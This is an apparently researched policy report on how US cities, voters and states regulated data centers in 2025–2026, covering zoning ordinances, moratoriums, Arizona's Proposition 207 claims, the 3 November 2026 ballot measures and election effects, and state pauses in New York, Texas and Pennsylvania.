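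Some cities adopt more detailed rules. Birmingham, Alabama, set 20 requirements for future hyperscale sites, as Blevins (2026) reported in *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*. In October 2026, Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, tightened its noise limits and required operators to post financial guarantees for dismantling abandoned sites, as De Leon (2026) reported in *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds*.

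Conditional-use permits, which Phoenix calls special permits, give a city more control over each project. But the council normally has to judge an application by standards in the code, and vague standards make a refusal easier to challenge. Tucson's March draft would have used a similar procedure, the special exception. The final rules instead require large data centers to go through the city's planned-development zoning. Councils generally have more freedom to refuse a rezoning than a permit.

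A city can also limit data centers to certain districts. St. Cloud's draft allows hyperscale sites only in its industrial district. The City of Phoenix staff report on the 2025 rules listed several commercial and industrial districts and proposed keeping data centers half a mile from high-capacity transit. Atlanta's council voted in 2024 to bar new data centers near rail stations and the Beltline, a loop of trails around the city's center. Keeping data centers away from transit leaves that land for homes and shops, which bring in more riders.

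A moratorium can block every project it covers while the city writes new rules, but when the moratorium ends, the old zoning code applies again unless the council has replaced it.

A ban has no end date, though a later council can repeal it. In a ten-minute special session on 28 October 2026, the council of Oro Valley, another town near Tucson, voted 7–0 to remove standalone data centers from all the town's zoning districts. The planning commission had recommended allowing some with a conditional-use permit. The council still allows "ancillary uses," such as a server room that supports another business on the same site (De Leon, 2026, *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now*).

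### What an ordinance for Scottsdale might contain

Scottsdale has little land for a hyperscale site, and its two older data centers cause no trouble, so it could apply light rules to small sites and require a permit for large ones. The outline below is adapted from other cities' rules. The 20 MW threshold is illustrative, set just above the 5 to 15 MW that staff give for sites like the existing two.

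| Subject | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A building used mainly to house servers; a company's own server room does not count | Offices and hospitals need servers too |
| Location | Industrial districts only, a quarter mile from homes | Keeps data centers off sites like the closing school |
| Permit | Required above 20 MW, including expansions, with a public hearing and letters to neighbors | Few people read legal notices |
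| Noise | Nighttime limits in both dBA and dBC, stricter for steady tones | dBA alone can miss a low hum |
| Water | A limit for the hottest day, no drinking water for cooling, monthly meter readings | Annual averages hide peaks |
| Power | A letter from the utility; generator tests only on weekdays in the daytime | Shows whether the power exists |
| Closure | A financial guarantee for dismantling the site | The operator may be gone by then |
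| Enforcement | Daily fines and the power to suspend the permit | Tucson residents found penalties missing |

Of Whitehead's three concerns, an ordinance like this would address noise and water much better than energy. The city can ask whether a utility has enough power, but it cannot control electricity prices through zoning.

### Findings and time limits for moratoriums

State law usually decides whether a city may declare a moratorium and for how long. Before declaring one, an Arizona city must publish 30 days' notice, hold a hearing and adopt written findings. The findings generally have to show that essential public facilities, such as water, sewers or streets, would otherwise run short. A council worried about its water supply might be able to show that, but probably not one worried only about noise. This may help explain why the Arizona governments covered in *Data Centers in the Desert*,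 an overview by the law firm Holland & Hart, changed their zoning ordinances instead of declaring moratoriums.

In Minnesota, a city council can stop development for up to a year while it studies or plans new rules, and it can extend the halt only in limited circumstances. Waite Park and St. Joseph, two of St. Cloud's neighbors, adopted one-year moratoriums, and Minneapolis adopted a six-month one.

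Under the US Constitution, the government owes compensation when it takes private property, but a temporary halt on development is not automatically a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled against landowners who could not build near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. It added that moratoriums longer than a year may deserve special skepticism. A city therefore reduces its legal risk if it keeps the halt short, states a reason and can show that staff are working on the new rules.

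### Projects that came before the rules

New rules usually do not bind a project whose right to build has vested. In Arizona, that generally happens once the city has issued a building permit and the owner has spent substantial money relying on it, though a statute or development agreement can protect a project earlier. This is fair to developers who followed the rules in force at the time, but it can mean that an ordinance adopted in response to a project does not apply to it.

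In Ahwatukee, a part of Phoenix, a neighborhood coalition argues that the city wrongly exempted a data center from the rules adopted in July 2025. Menlo Digital is building the data center, which is about a million square feet. The residents have filed a notice of claim, the step before a lawsuit, for $1 million in lost property value and $10 million for continuing nuisances (Focal News, *Ahwatukee Residents File $11M Claim to Halt 1M-Square-Foot Data Center*, 2026). They also want a judge to stop construction. Klepp (2026) reported the planned legal action in *Ahwatukee residents will seek $11 million from Phoenix over data center construction*. The case will probably depend on what permits Menlo held, and how much it had spent, when the new rules took effect.

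### Proposition 207

Phoenix also faces claims from landowners who say its rules are too restrictive. They rely on Proposition 207, which Arizona voters passed in 2006. It lets owners demand compensation if a new land-use law takes away an existing right to use their property and lowers its market value, provided they owned the land before the law took effect. A city can pay, contest the claim in court or agree not to enforce the rule on that property.

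Suppose a data center developer would pay $400,000 an acre for a 50-acre site, and a warehouse builder would pay $150,000 an acre. A rule that excludes data centers would then cost the landowner $12.5 million (50 × $250,000). Waiving the rule would cost the city budget nothing, but neighbors would lose its protection.

The owner first has to show that the old code allowed a data center on the site. If the site needed a rezoning anyway, the new rule may not have taken any right from the owner. In Scottsdale, where the code does not mention data centers, the owner and the city could argue at length over whether one counted as an office, a warehouse or a use the city never allowed.

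Proposition 207 also exempts rules that protect public health and safety. Phoenix used the phrase "to Safeguard Health and Safety" in the headline of its 2025 announcement of the update, perhaps because of this exemption. A limit on nighttime noise fits the exemption more easily than a rule that reserves land near transit for housing.

Nearly a dozen parties connected with proposed data centers have made demands over the Phoenix rules, according to AZBEX, an Arizona construction news service. In January 2026, the Phoenix council passed an amended "binding waiver" for a data center site called Sheely Center, according to tldrgov's automated summary, *City Council Formal Meeting* (2026). The term "waiver" suggests that the city agreed not to apply some of its rules there.

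Marana adopted its data center rules in December 2024, ahead of the applications it expected. Town of Marana's *Town Clarifies Data Center Review Process and Development Standards* (2026) describes the process that led to the rules as a year long. On 30 July 2026, TMR Investors, the majority owner of a planned development of about 1,780 acres, claimed that the rules had cost it $350 million. Cree's *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* (2026) calls the claim a lawsuit.

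Under the proposed settlement, TMR would drop the claim and could build a data center on up to 93 acres without a rezoning. De Leon (2026) reported in *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* that most of the town's standards for noise, water, power and design would still apply as contract terms. The public would mainly lose the hearings and council vote that a rezoning requires. TMR would also pay $4 million for public projects and give about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery, but only if someone builds a data center.

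The size of the claim is doubtful. The plan for the area allows 93 acres of industrial land, so $350 million works out to about $3.8 million an acre. Even in Northern Virginia, some data center land sold for $2 million an acre or less in late 2022. TMR may also be counting losses on the rest of its land. Council member Jackie McGuire called the claim weak and said the amount was far from those seen in Phoenix.

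The settlement does not limit how much groundwater a data center could pump. To offset its pumping, an operator could deliver other water to the town, hand over credits for stored water or pay $600 an acre-foot, a fee that would rise each year. The 200 MW site with cooling towers from the earlier water calculation would owe about $850,000 a year, which is small for a project worth billions. The fee would not replace the water lost from neighbors' wells. Council member Patrick Cavanaugh said wells in the area are fragile and many residents have lower incomes.

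On 1 December the council split 3–3, with one member not voting, and agreed to reconsider the matter on 15 December. Council member John Officer, who favored the deal, wanted to add a requirement that the site follow any stricter rules the town adopts later. Without it, the current terms would continue to apply to those 93 acres unless both sides agreed to change them. A resident asked for a deadline to build and for caps on power, floor area and pumping.

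Supporters of Arizona's Proposition 207 can argue that if a whole town benefits from keeping data centers out, one landowner should not bear the cost. That argument is fair when the owner had the right to build and a buyer was willing to pay for that right. But a small town may give in to a weak claim because it cannot risk losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The Arizona Republic's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* (2026) describes the law as an obstacle to restrictions across the state.

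Scottsdale still has a reason to act early, because rules adopted now would apply before any project has vested rights. The case is weaker, though, because Marana's experience shows that early rules can still lead to a legal claim. The city would reduce that risk by basing its rules on measured noise and water use, and by checking which properties could have hosted a data center under the old code.

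### Minneapolis, St. Cloud and Peoria

The Minneapolis city council approved a six-month moratorium on data center development on 25 June 2026 (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council*). It took effect without Mayor Jacob Frey's signature and exempted downtown projects under 350,000 square feet. It was due to end on 21 November, so the city must have counted the six months from before the June vote.

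Minneapolis city staff then proposed allowing new data centers only downtown, with up to 175,000 square feet of server space. The planning commission wanted a limit of 50,000 square feet and a council vote on every project. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026) describes a compromise that would allow up to 150,000 square feet in existing downtown buildings that also have other uses. Most of the roughly 1,600 written comments opposed data centers, and nearly half called for a ban. Labor organizations asked for looser rules, including permission to build outside downtown.

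In a Minneapolis City Council committee on 9 November, attempts to ban data centers or require council approval for each one failed 6–6, with one member absent. Three days later, the full council voted 7–6 to pass a data center ordinance that included the approval requirement, a second choice for members who had wanted a ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026).

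Mayor Frey vetoed the ordinance, saying that case-by-case approval would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a ban. He offered to sign the version that staff had first proposed. Supporters of the requirement could answer that many cities already vote on large projects one at a time. Frey's objection is strongest if the ordinance gives the council no standards for deciding, because a developer could then meet every written rule and still not know whether the council would approve the project.

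The Minneapolis council failed to override the veto on 20 November, and the moratorium ended with no new rules in place (McBride, 2026, *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*). The council took a step to speed up a replacement, according to CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance*. The planning commission's hearing is scheduled for 14 December and the final vote for 17 December, nearly four weeks after the moratorium ended, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). For now, the city's old rules apply because some council members held out for the strictest new ones.

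St. Cloud is less rushed because it has no data center proposal to review. Besides the distance and permit requirements, its draft would require developers to study noise, vibration and effects on the community, save water and use renewable energy. Hyperscale sites would also have to connect to the city's water system, according to MPR News' *St. Cloud considers new rules for data centers* (2026). That would let the city meter their water use. Marana instead refuses to supply drinking water for cooling, which protects its supply but can lead an operator to drill a well.

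Leaders in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix, agreed in September 2026 to update the city's data center zoning rules, which were about 20 years old, according to Santa Cruz in *Metro Phoenix city to tighten data center rules after 20 years*. Those rules were written before data centers drew hundreds of megawatts.

### What happens after the rules are written

Cities that adopt stricter rules can still approve data centers. Marana has approved two hyperscale projects since adopting its 2024 ordinance, and in October one council member said he regretted backing them. Monticello, southeast of St. Cloud, adopted an ordinance in April 2026, and its council was due to consider on 30 November whether to let a hyperscale project move forward.

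Opponents have reason to care about the ordinance a city writes during a moratorium. If they want no data centers at all, the ordinance can be a setback, because developers will know exactly what they must do to win approval. If they mainly want quieter buildings and limits on water use, the ordinance matters more than the pause. Developers may also prefer clear rules to a series of moratoriums, since they can then estimate the cost of complying before they buy land.

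## Ballot measures and elections in 2026

In many places, residents can put data center rules on the ballot themselves, without waiting for a council to act. On 3 November 2026, voters sided with opponents of data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally from the election tracker Ballotpedia. Most of the measures restrict future projects, and few overturned an earlier council decision. It is far less clear how much data centers influenced the elections for governor and Congress that day.

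### How a measure reaches the ballot

Residents can propose a new rule through an initiative by drafting it and collecting signatures. They can also petition for a referendum, in which voters keep or reject a decision the council has already made. A council can also put a question to voters itself, as Boulder City, Nevada, did.

The number of signatures needed varies widely. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion data center needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of the city's voters in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Organizers collect extra signatures because officials reject invalid ones. In Frederick County, Maryland, officials rejected about one in eight of the 24,053 signatures against a data center rezoning, but more than enough remained to meet the requirement.

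Many petitions fail before anyone votes. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Marana's town clerk rejected petitions against a 600-acre data center campus because they lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not subject to a referendum.

Even a successful petition may not lead to a vote. Residents of Mason, Michigan, thought their city's data center ordinance was too weak and submitted 700 signatures against it. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a referendum, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same text again at its next meeting.

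### What each kind of measure can do

| Measure | Effect | Can it stop an approved project? |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum on a rezoning | Voters keep or cancel the council's decision | Yes, if the petition meets the deadline |
| Ban or size cap | Prohibits some or all data centers | Only if the right to build has not vested |
| Moratorium | Halts projects for a set time | Only if the right to build has not vested |
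| Voter approval for large projects | Gives voters a veto over later proposals | Usually not |
| Voter approval for tax deals | Gives voters a veto over later subsidies | No |
| Advisory question | Tells officials what voters want | No |

A referendum is the most direct way to stop an approved project. A valid petition usually suspends the council's decision until the vote, so the developer cannot start building under it. Coweta County, Georgia, will hold such a referendum on Project Sail in January 2027.

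A ban passed by voters, like a council ordinance, usually can't stop a developer who already has vested rights. A measure requiring voter approval for tax deals leaves existing deals in place. It can discourage later projects that depend on a subsidy, but a company that doesn't need the money can build anyway.

### Port Washington and Monterey Park

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an initiative limiting the city's use of tax increment districts, which reserve a project's new property tax for its costs. It requires voters' approval for any new district that would cost more than $10 million or contain property already worth at least that much. The vote was 2,710 to 1,371, or about 66 percent in favor. Opponents proposed the initiative in response to a $458 million district that the city had created to support a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. It passed too late to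 affect that project. The $15 billion campus is still under construction, according to *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026).

Business groups sued to block the Port Washington measure, arguing that such rules make it harder to build housing and factories. They have a point, because the measure's $10 million threshold is about 2% of what the city committed to the data center. A fairly ordinary development could now need a citywide vote if it asked for this kind of support.

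In June, about 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles, approved a city council proposal to add a ban on data centers to the land-use section of the city's plan. A California council generally cannot repeal a rule adopted by voters without their approval, so this ban is more durable than the one in Oro Valley, Arizona, which a later council could reverse with a single vote.

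Opponents won all six local votes on data centers before November. One was an August advisory vote in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, where 87 percent of voters said they did not support data centers. Residents had learned that village leaders had held preliminary talks with a developer.

### The results of 3 November

Late on election night, measures to restrict data centers had passed or were leading in 33 places, and about a dozen had no reported results. Supporters had won once, in North Dakota. Those figures come from the news service Stateline, whose article Whalen (2026) republished as *Voters across the country reject data centers*. Bonatesta's later count sorts the opponents' 40 wins as follows:

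| Outcome | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning introduced | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Rezoning rejected | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
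| Development terms rejected | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Data centers on city land rejected | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

The results were not yet certified, but Schulz reported the same total on 10 November. Fortune counted 45 measures, again with only one win for supporters, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Counts probably differ because some measures cover large developments in general, and each counter must judge whether those are about data centers.

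The number of wins is a poor measure of how many projects were stopped. Nine of the 40 votes were only advisory. Five rejected decisions that local officials had already made, but four of those concerned the same Wilmington project. The fifth, in Ashville, rejected an outline to guide the village's negotiations with the company EdgeConneX. The bans and moratoriums may stop other proposals that did not yet have vested rights.

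Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Stateline described these as votes in 21 municipalities, but Wilmington had four, so at most 18 municipalities voted. Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centers, helped many of them draft the ballot language.

Voters in the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That cap excludes every hyperscale site but would allow a data center as small as the 12 MW project in Marietta, Georgia. Trapnell also lists outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana. Bonatesta counts only three full bans in Ohio, so two of those five probably have narrow exceptions.

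Grove City, Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A 200 MW data center with dry coolers would fall far below the water limit but would still need a vote because of its power demand. The two Adams County measures introduced zoning in areas that had none, so officials there can refuse projects, which officials in Angelina County, Texas, could not do.

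Opponents also tried to ban data centers above 25 MW throughout Ohio by amending the state constitution. The attorney general cleared the proposal for signature gathering on 26 March, and the campaign had until 1 July to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or about 4,300 a day. The amendment evidently did not reach the November ballot, since all 21 of Ohio's data center measures were local. Local petitions need far fewer signatures, and voters in four towns approved the same 25 MW limit.

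The Illinois votes went heavily against data centers, but they were not binding, so local officials can still approve projects. Miller (2026) reported in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* that nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet said the city council should not approve data centers for AI. In four townships in Madison County, across the Mississippi River from St. Louis, between 74 and 83 percent opposed future data centers.

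### Janesville, Boulder City and Harwood

Janesville's measure passed with 62.82 percent of the vote in unofficial results. It applies only to a former General Motors plant that has stood vacant for about two decades, where any development worth more than $450 million will now need voters' approval. A data center proposal for the site had already failed before the vote, so the measure affects only future proposals.

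Business groups replied that the site already needs about $30 million of environmental cleanup. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said requiring a referendum adds uncertainty that can "cause investment to move elsewhere." The risk is real, because the rule would also apply to a large car factory, which many residents would probably welcome. But voters could approve the factory, and the $450 million threshold leaves out most smaller projects.

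In Boulder City, near Las Vegas, nearly 71 percent of voters rejected allowing data centers on about 14,000 acres of city-owned land in the Eldorado Valley. *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026) reports that the city leases land there for solar power and that supporters wanted new revenue to replace leases that are due to expire. Opponents cited concerns about water and power. Residents had also spent months fighting another data center, proposed for federal land within the city limits, which the vote did not cover. A federal board threw out that project's approval in October after the city appealed.

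Boulder City's voters also re-elected Mayor Joe Hardy with about 77 percent of the vote, although he had said he was open to a data center because of the revenue. If every voter voted in both contests, at least 48 percent of them both rejected data centers and supported Hardy.

The only measure that data center supporters won on 3 November was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. About 75 percent voted against additional review requirements for large industrial developments, including data centers. The requirements were milder than a ban and also covered other industries, so some voters may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to data centers. Similarly, some Janesville voters may have sided with data center opponents for unrelated reasons.

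### Why the wins overstate average opinion

Opponents usually start a petition for a ballot measure because a developer has proposed a data center nearby, and they need enough angry neighbors to collect the signatures. A town where most people welcome data centers, or have never thought about them, is therefore unlikely to hold a vote.

Suppose there are 100 towns of equal size, and 45 percent of voters oppose data centers in 50 of them, 60 percent in 30, and 75 percent in 20. If petitions succeed only in the last 20, opponents win every vote with 75 percent, even though average opposition across all the towns is about 56 percent and half the towns would have voted to allow data centers.

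The 40-to-1 record looks even stronger because it counts only measures that reached the ballot. It leaves out the Joplin petition, which fell well short, and the ruling in Independence. Half the contests were in Ohio, where a single campaign helped spread them.

The number of voters was also small. More Perfect Union, a progressive media outlet, reported a total of 265,967 votes, 77 percent of them for restrictions, in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). Some places were still counting at the time. Georgia's Senate race alone drew nearly 4.2 million votes, about 16 times as many, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

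Selection probably does not explain the whole result, though. In national polls, most people who take a side oppose a local data center. In the UMass poll, 86 percent of those who took a side were opposed, compared with 77 percent in More Perfect Union's count. Opponents would therefore probably win in most randomly chosen towns, but not in 40 of every 41. The lower ballot figure may also reflect voters who dislike data centers but hesitate to ban them or to require a citywide vote on every large project.

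In December 2026, Clarksville, Arkansas, is due to vote on bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote on a data center ban.

### Contests for office

Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after taking hard lines on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to pause all new projects, and in Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a moratorium. In Ohio, Amy Acton also campaigned against data centers. Shares in AI and data center companies fell sharply after the results.

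In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican incumbents on the state's Public Service Commission with Democrats after a campaign about power bills. Fortune (2025) reported signs that data centers had resonated with voters in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey, but noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with them in mind. The commission approved nearly 10 gigawatts of supply for Georgia Power that December, before the new commissioners took office.

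In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline." Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In Pennsylvania, two Democrats who had focused on data centers took House seats from Republicans, according to Heatmap News' *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026). Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) points to another surprise Democratic win, in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

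Newsweek, which had scored members of Congress on AI policy, found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election were "boosters." But Republicans in general scored as supporters of data centers, so many boosters would lose in a bad year for the party whatever voters thought of the issue. A fairer test of the issue's effect would compare boosters and skeptics of the same party in equally competitive districts.

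Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, yet Democrats who featured the issue tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. Campaigns may also have used the advertisements most in hard-to-win seats. Either explanation would obscure a real effect, so this comparison cannot show whether the advertisements helped.

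Local races are a more direct test of whether voters punish officials for approving a project. In Box Elder County, Utah, the county commission gained two new members after a controversy over the Stratos data center (Marchant, 2026, *After data center controversy*). In Boulder City, however, both city council incumbents kept their seats, and a challenger who campaigned mainly against data centers finished third.

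### What the NBC exit poll can show

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor when they chose a candidate for Congress. The figure combines AI with data centers, and crucial factors with major ones, but many people cited it as proof that data centers had decided the election.

First, a voter who fears losing a job to AI and a voter who objects to a data center near home could give the same answer to the question. Stateline describes the question as covering "AI and data centers," while Reason refers to "AI data centers." If Reason's wording is correct, the question was narrower, but some voters would still have had AI itself in mind.

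The figure also combines people who called the issue crucial with those who called it one major factor, and a voter can name many major factors. In an NBC survey shortly before the election, only 3 percent chose AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Both results can be true, because someone who worries most about the cost of living can also care about data centers, especially if they blame data centers for a higher power bill. Heath reported that the Associated Press also found that the issue motivated voters less than the cost of living.

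The answer also doesn't show which side a voter took, or whether the issue changed their vote. Most of the 56 percent were probably opponents, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against a local data center nationally and in every Senate battleground. But most Republicans who opposed one still voted for Republicans. In ABC's figures, 93 percent of people who considered themselves Republicans backed the party's House candidates, a share that would be lower if data centers had made many Republicans switch. The issue could have moved more independents, who favored Democrats by 56 to 39 percent, but they had many other reasons to vote that way.

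Such answers don't show whether data centers changed anyone's vote. In Nevada, a quarter of voters called data centers a crucial factor, and this group backed the Democrat Aaron Ford for governor by more than two to one. That gave him a lead within the group equal to at least 8 percent of all voters, but the lead would be the same if his supporters there had already planned to vote for him. David Damore, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Heath that these voters probably leaned Democratic already and that there was no evidence the issue had raised turnout.

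Results from places that voted on data centers are better evidence because they show how the same community voted on both the issue and the candidates. In Boulder City, Republican Governor Joe Lombardo did slightly better than in 2022, although his share fell by about five points across the surrounding county. Conneaut, Ohio, backed limits on data centers by about two to one but split between the candidates for governor. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably flipped few votes. Two towns cannot establish that for the whole country, but they show that voters can decisively reject data centers and still choose candidates on other grounds.

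## State and federal government: pausing construction or overriding local refusals

Cities and counties get their zoning power from their state, which can usually limit it. A state can therefore halt a data center that a town wants or allow one it has refused. Most new state measures in 2026 made data centers harder to build. Federal policy has favored construction but has mostly left land-use decisions to states and local governments.

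### Who controls what

States write the zoning laws, issue most air and water permits and regulate the prices of private utilities. The federal government controls its own land and the terms of interstate electricity transmission. It also sets pollution standards and requires permits for some environmental damage, such as filling wetlands. Data centers need no general federal approval, and a president cannot order a county to rezone farmland for one.

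Congress could go further and limit local power over data centers, as it did for cell towers in 1996. Under that law, a city can still turn down a particular site, but it has to give its reasons in writing and cannot shut out mobile service altogether. The case for a similar data center law is weaker, because a data center can often be built elsewhere, while a cell tower has to stand near its users.

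### New York's pause

New York has a statewide pause on large data centers, which Governor Kathy Hochul imposed by executive order on 14 July 2026. The legislature had passed its own pause on 4 June, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more for a year (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Hochul's office said that working through the bill with legislative leaders would take time and that she might still sign it (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). She had not acted on it by 2 September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026).

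The order lasts up to a year and applies only to data centers above 50 MW, so it does not stop a 30 MW data center, which the bill would. It exempts hospitals, research centers, educational institutions and projects that already have permits to begin construction. Kosek and Lee (2026) point out in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that it covers expansions. The law firm Cuddy & Feder adds that it also covers pending applications the state had not yet declared complete.

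New York's executive order tells the state's environmental agency to hold back its own permits for data centers while the state studies their effects. Towns can still rezone land for data centers, but the order is usually enough to stop a large site, because dozens of diesel generators normally need a state air permit. As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to New York's grid, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

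Besides pausing construction, the bill would require data centers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources and would put them in separate rate classes for water and electricity. Hochul is pursuing some similar aims through state agencies, partly with rules that would require data centers to produce or bring their own power.

### Maine's veto and other states

Maine nearly became the first state to pause data center construction when its legislature passed a bill to halt it until November 2027. Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026) reported on 20 April that Governor Janet Mills was expected to sign the bill, but she vetoed it four days later. Her objection concerned exemptions and a $550 million plan to redevelop an old industrial site in the town of Jay, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a law firm's survey of the states.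 The legislature failed to override the veto, and Mills then set up an advisory council to develop a long-term policy.

The dispute over Jay shows how hard it is to write a statewide pause. Many voters may like the idea, but the bill also has to deal with individual places that may badly want their projects.

Legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by September. Governors have moved faster, because an executive order needs no vote.

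| State | Step in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order, July | Pauses state permits above 50 MW for up to a year |
| Texas | Governor's order, August | Pauses new grid connections during an audit |
| Pennsylvania | Governor's order, August | Withholds state permits until local governments approve |
| Maine | Bill, vetoed in April | Would have paused construction until November 2027 |
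| Georgia | Two bills, failed | Would have imposed moratoriums |
| Maryland | Governor's plan, September | Proposes rules but no pause |
| South Dakota | Law, March | Confirms that local governments can limit or ban data centers |
| Florida | Law, May | Keeps siting decisions local and protects ratepayers |

The Maryland row comes from *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026), and most of the other rows come from McGuireWoods.

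Texas used its control of the grid to pause connections. Most of the state has its own grid, which state regulators oversee, so the pause applies even in places like Angelina County, where local officials had no power to refuse a project. It may not apply to a data center that generates all its own electricity from gas. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a wider pause.

Pennsylvania has no moratorium, but its order gives towns a stronger position than they have almost anywhere else. If the developer of a project above 25 MW accepts the state's standards, the state and local reviews run at the same time. Those standards include paying the full cost of grid upgrades, saving water and signing a community benefit agreement. For other projects, the state environmental agency will not start its review until every local approval is in place. In both cases, a local refusal stops the project. McGuireWoods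 warns developers that this may work as a moratorium in many places.

The order also bans non-disclosure agreements between developers and state agencies. It does not appear to cover agreements with county officials, who are often the first to know about a project.

### What Georgia's next governor could do

Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned for governor of Georgia on a one-year moratorium. In a speech to legislators in early December, she promised an executive order to pause tax incentives for data centers but did not mention the moratorium (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*). Her aides say she is still committed to it.

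After she takes office in January 2027, Bottoms could try to copy Hochul and have state agencies hold back permits. Georgia's Environmental Protection Division issues air permits for generators and turbines and permits for large water withdrawals, so delays there would affect most big sites. But Hochul's order relies on a New York law that requires the state to study the environmental effects of private projects before it permits them. Georgia's nearest equivalent mainly covers the government's own projects. A developer whose application met every written requirement could argue in court that the state had no legal reason to withhold the permit.

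Suspending the state's regional reviews would achieve even less. When Georgia stopped accepting data centers for review in 2025, councils could still approve them.

Halting local approvals in Georgia would require legislation, and even a new law might be challenged because the state constitution gives cities and counties the power to zone and lets the legislature set the procedures for using it. Legislators could probably defend a pause on state permits or grid connections more easily. Bluestein and colleagues describe an analysis by lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland, who question whether a governor could impose a statewide moratorium alone. The lawyers think a temporary or narrower pause is possible, especially if the legislature supports it.

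That support is uncertain because Democrats won the Georgia House in November but Republicans still control the Senate. Axios reported that about 20 data center measures failed in the 2026 session, including the two moratorium proposals. In WTOP's *Democrats see Georgia’s failure to curb data centers as an electoral gift* (2026), Judy Mullis, who is fighting a project near Newnan, said, "I think they had the opportunity to do the right thing, and they didn't."

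Shelia Edwards, a newly elected member of the Public Service Commission, agrees with Bottoms and thinks the moratorium "should be longer than a year," according to WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The commission cannot block a rezoning, but its new Democratic majority could demand stricter terms in Georgia Power's contracts with data centers. Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* reports that legal limits and the slow pace of energy planning may weaken the effect at first. Large new customers in Georgia can also choose their electricity supplier, and the commission does not set the prices electric cooperatives charge.

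### Which Georgia projects a pause would miss

Todd Pownall lives in Dallas, a city in Paulding County, next to the site of an approved large data center. "It's right behind my house," he told WSB-TV. He and his neighbors are pleased that a commissioner wants a moratorium, but it may come too late to stop this project.

A pause on new projects would normally not affect any project whose right to build has vested. In Georgia that can happen early, because courts there have held that owners who file a proper permit application are entitled to a decision under the zoning in force when they applied. Microsoft's site in Tyrone and the buildings already going up on the QTS campus in Fayette County would almost certainly be safe.

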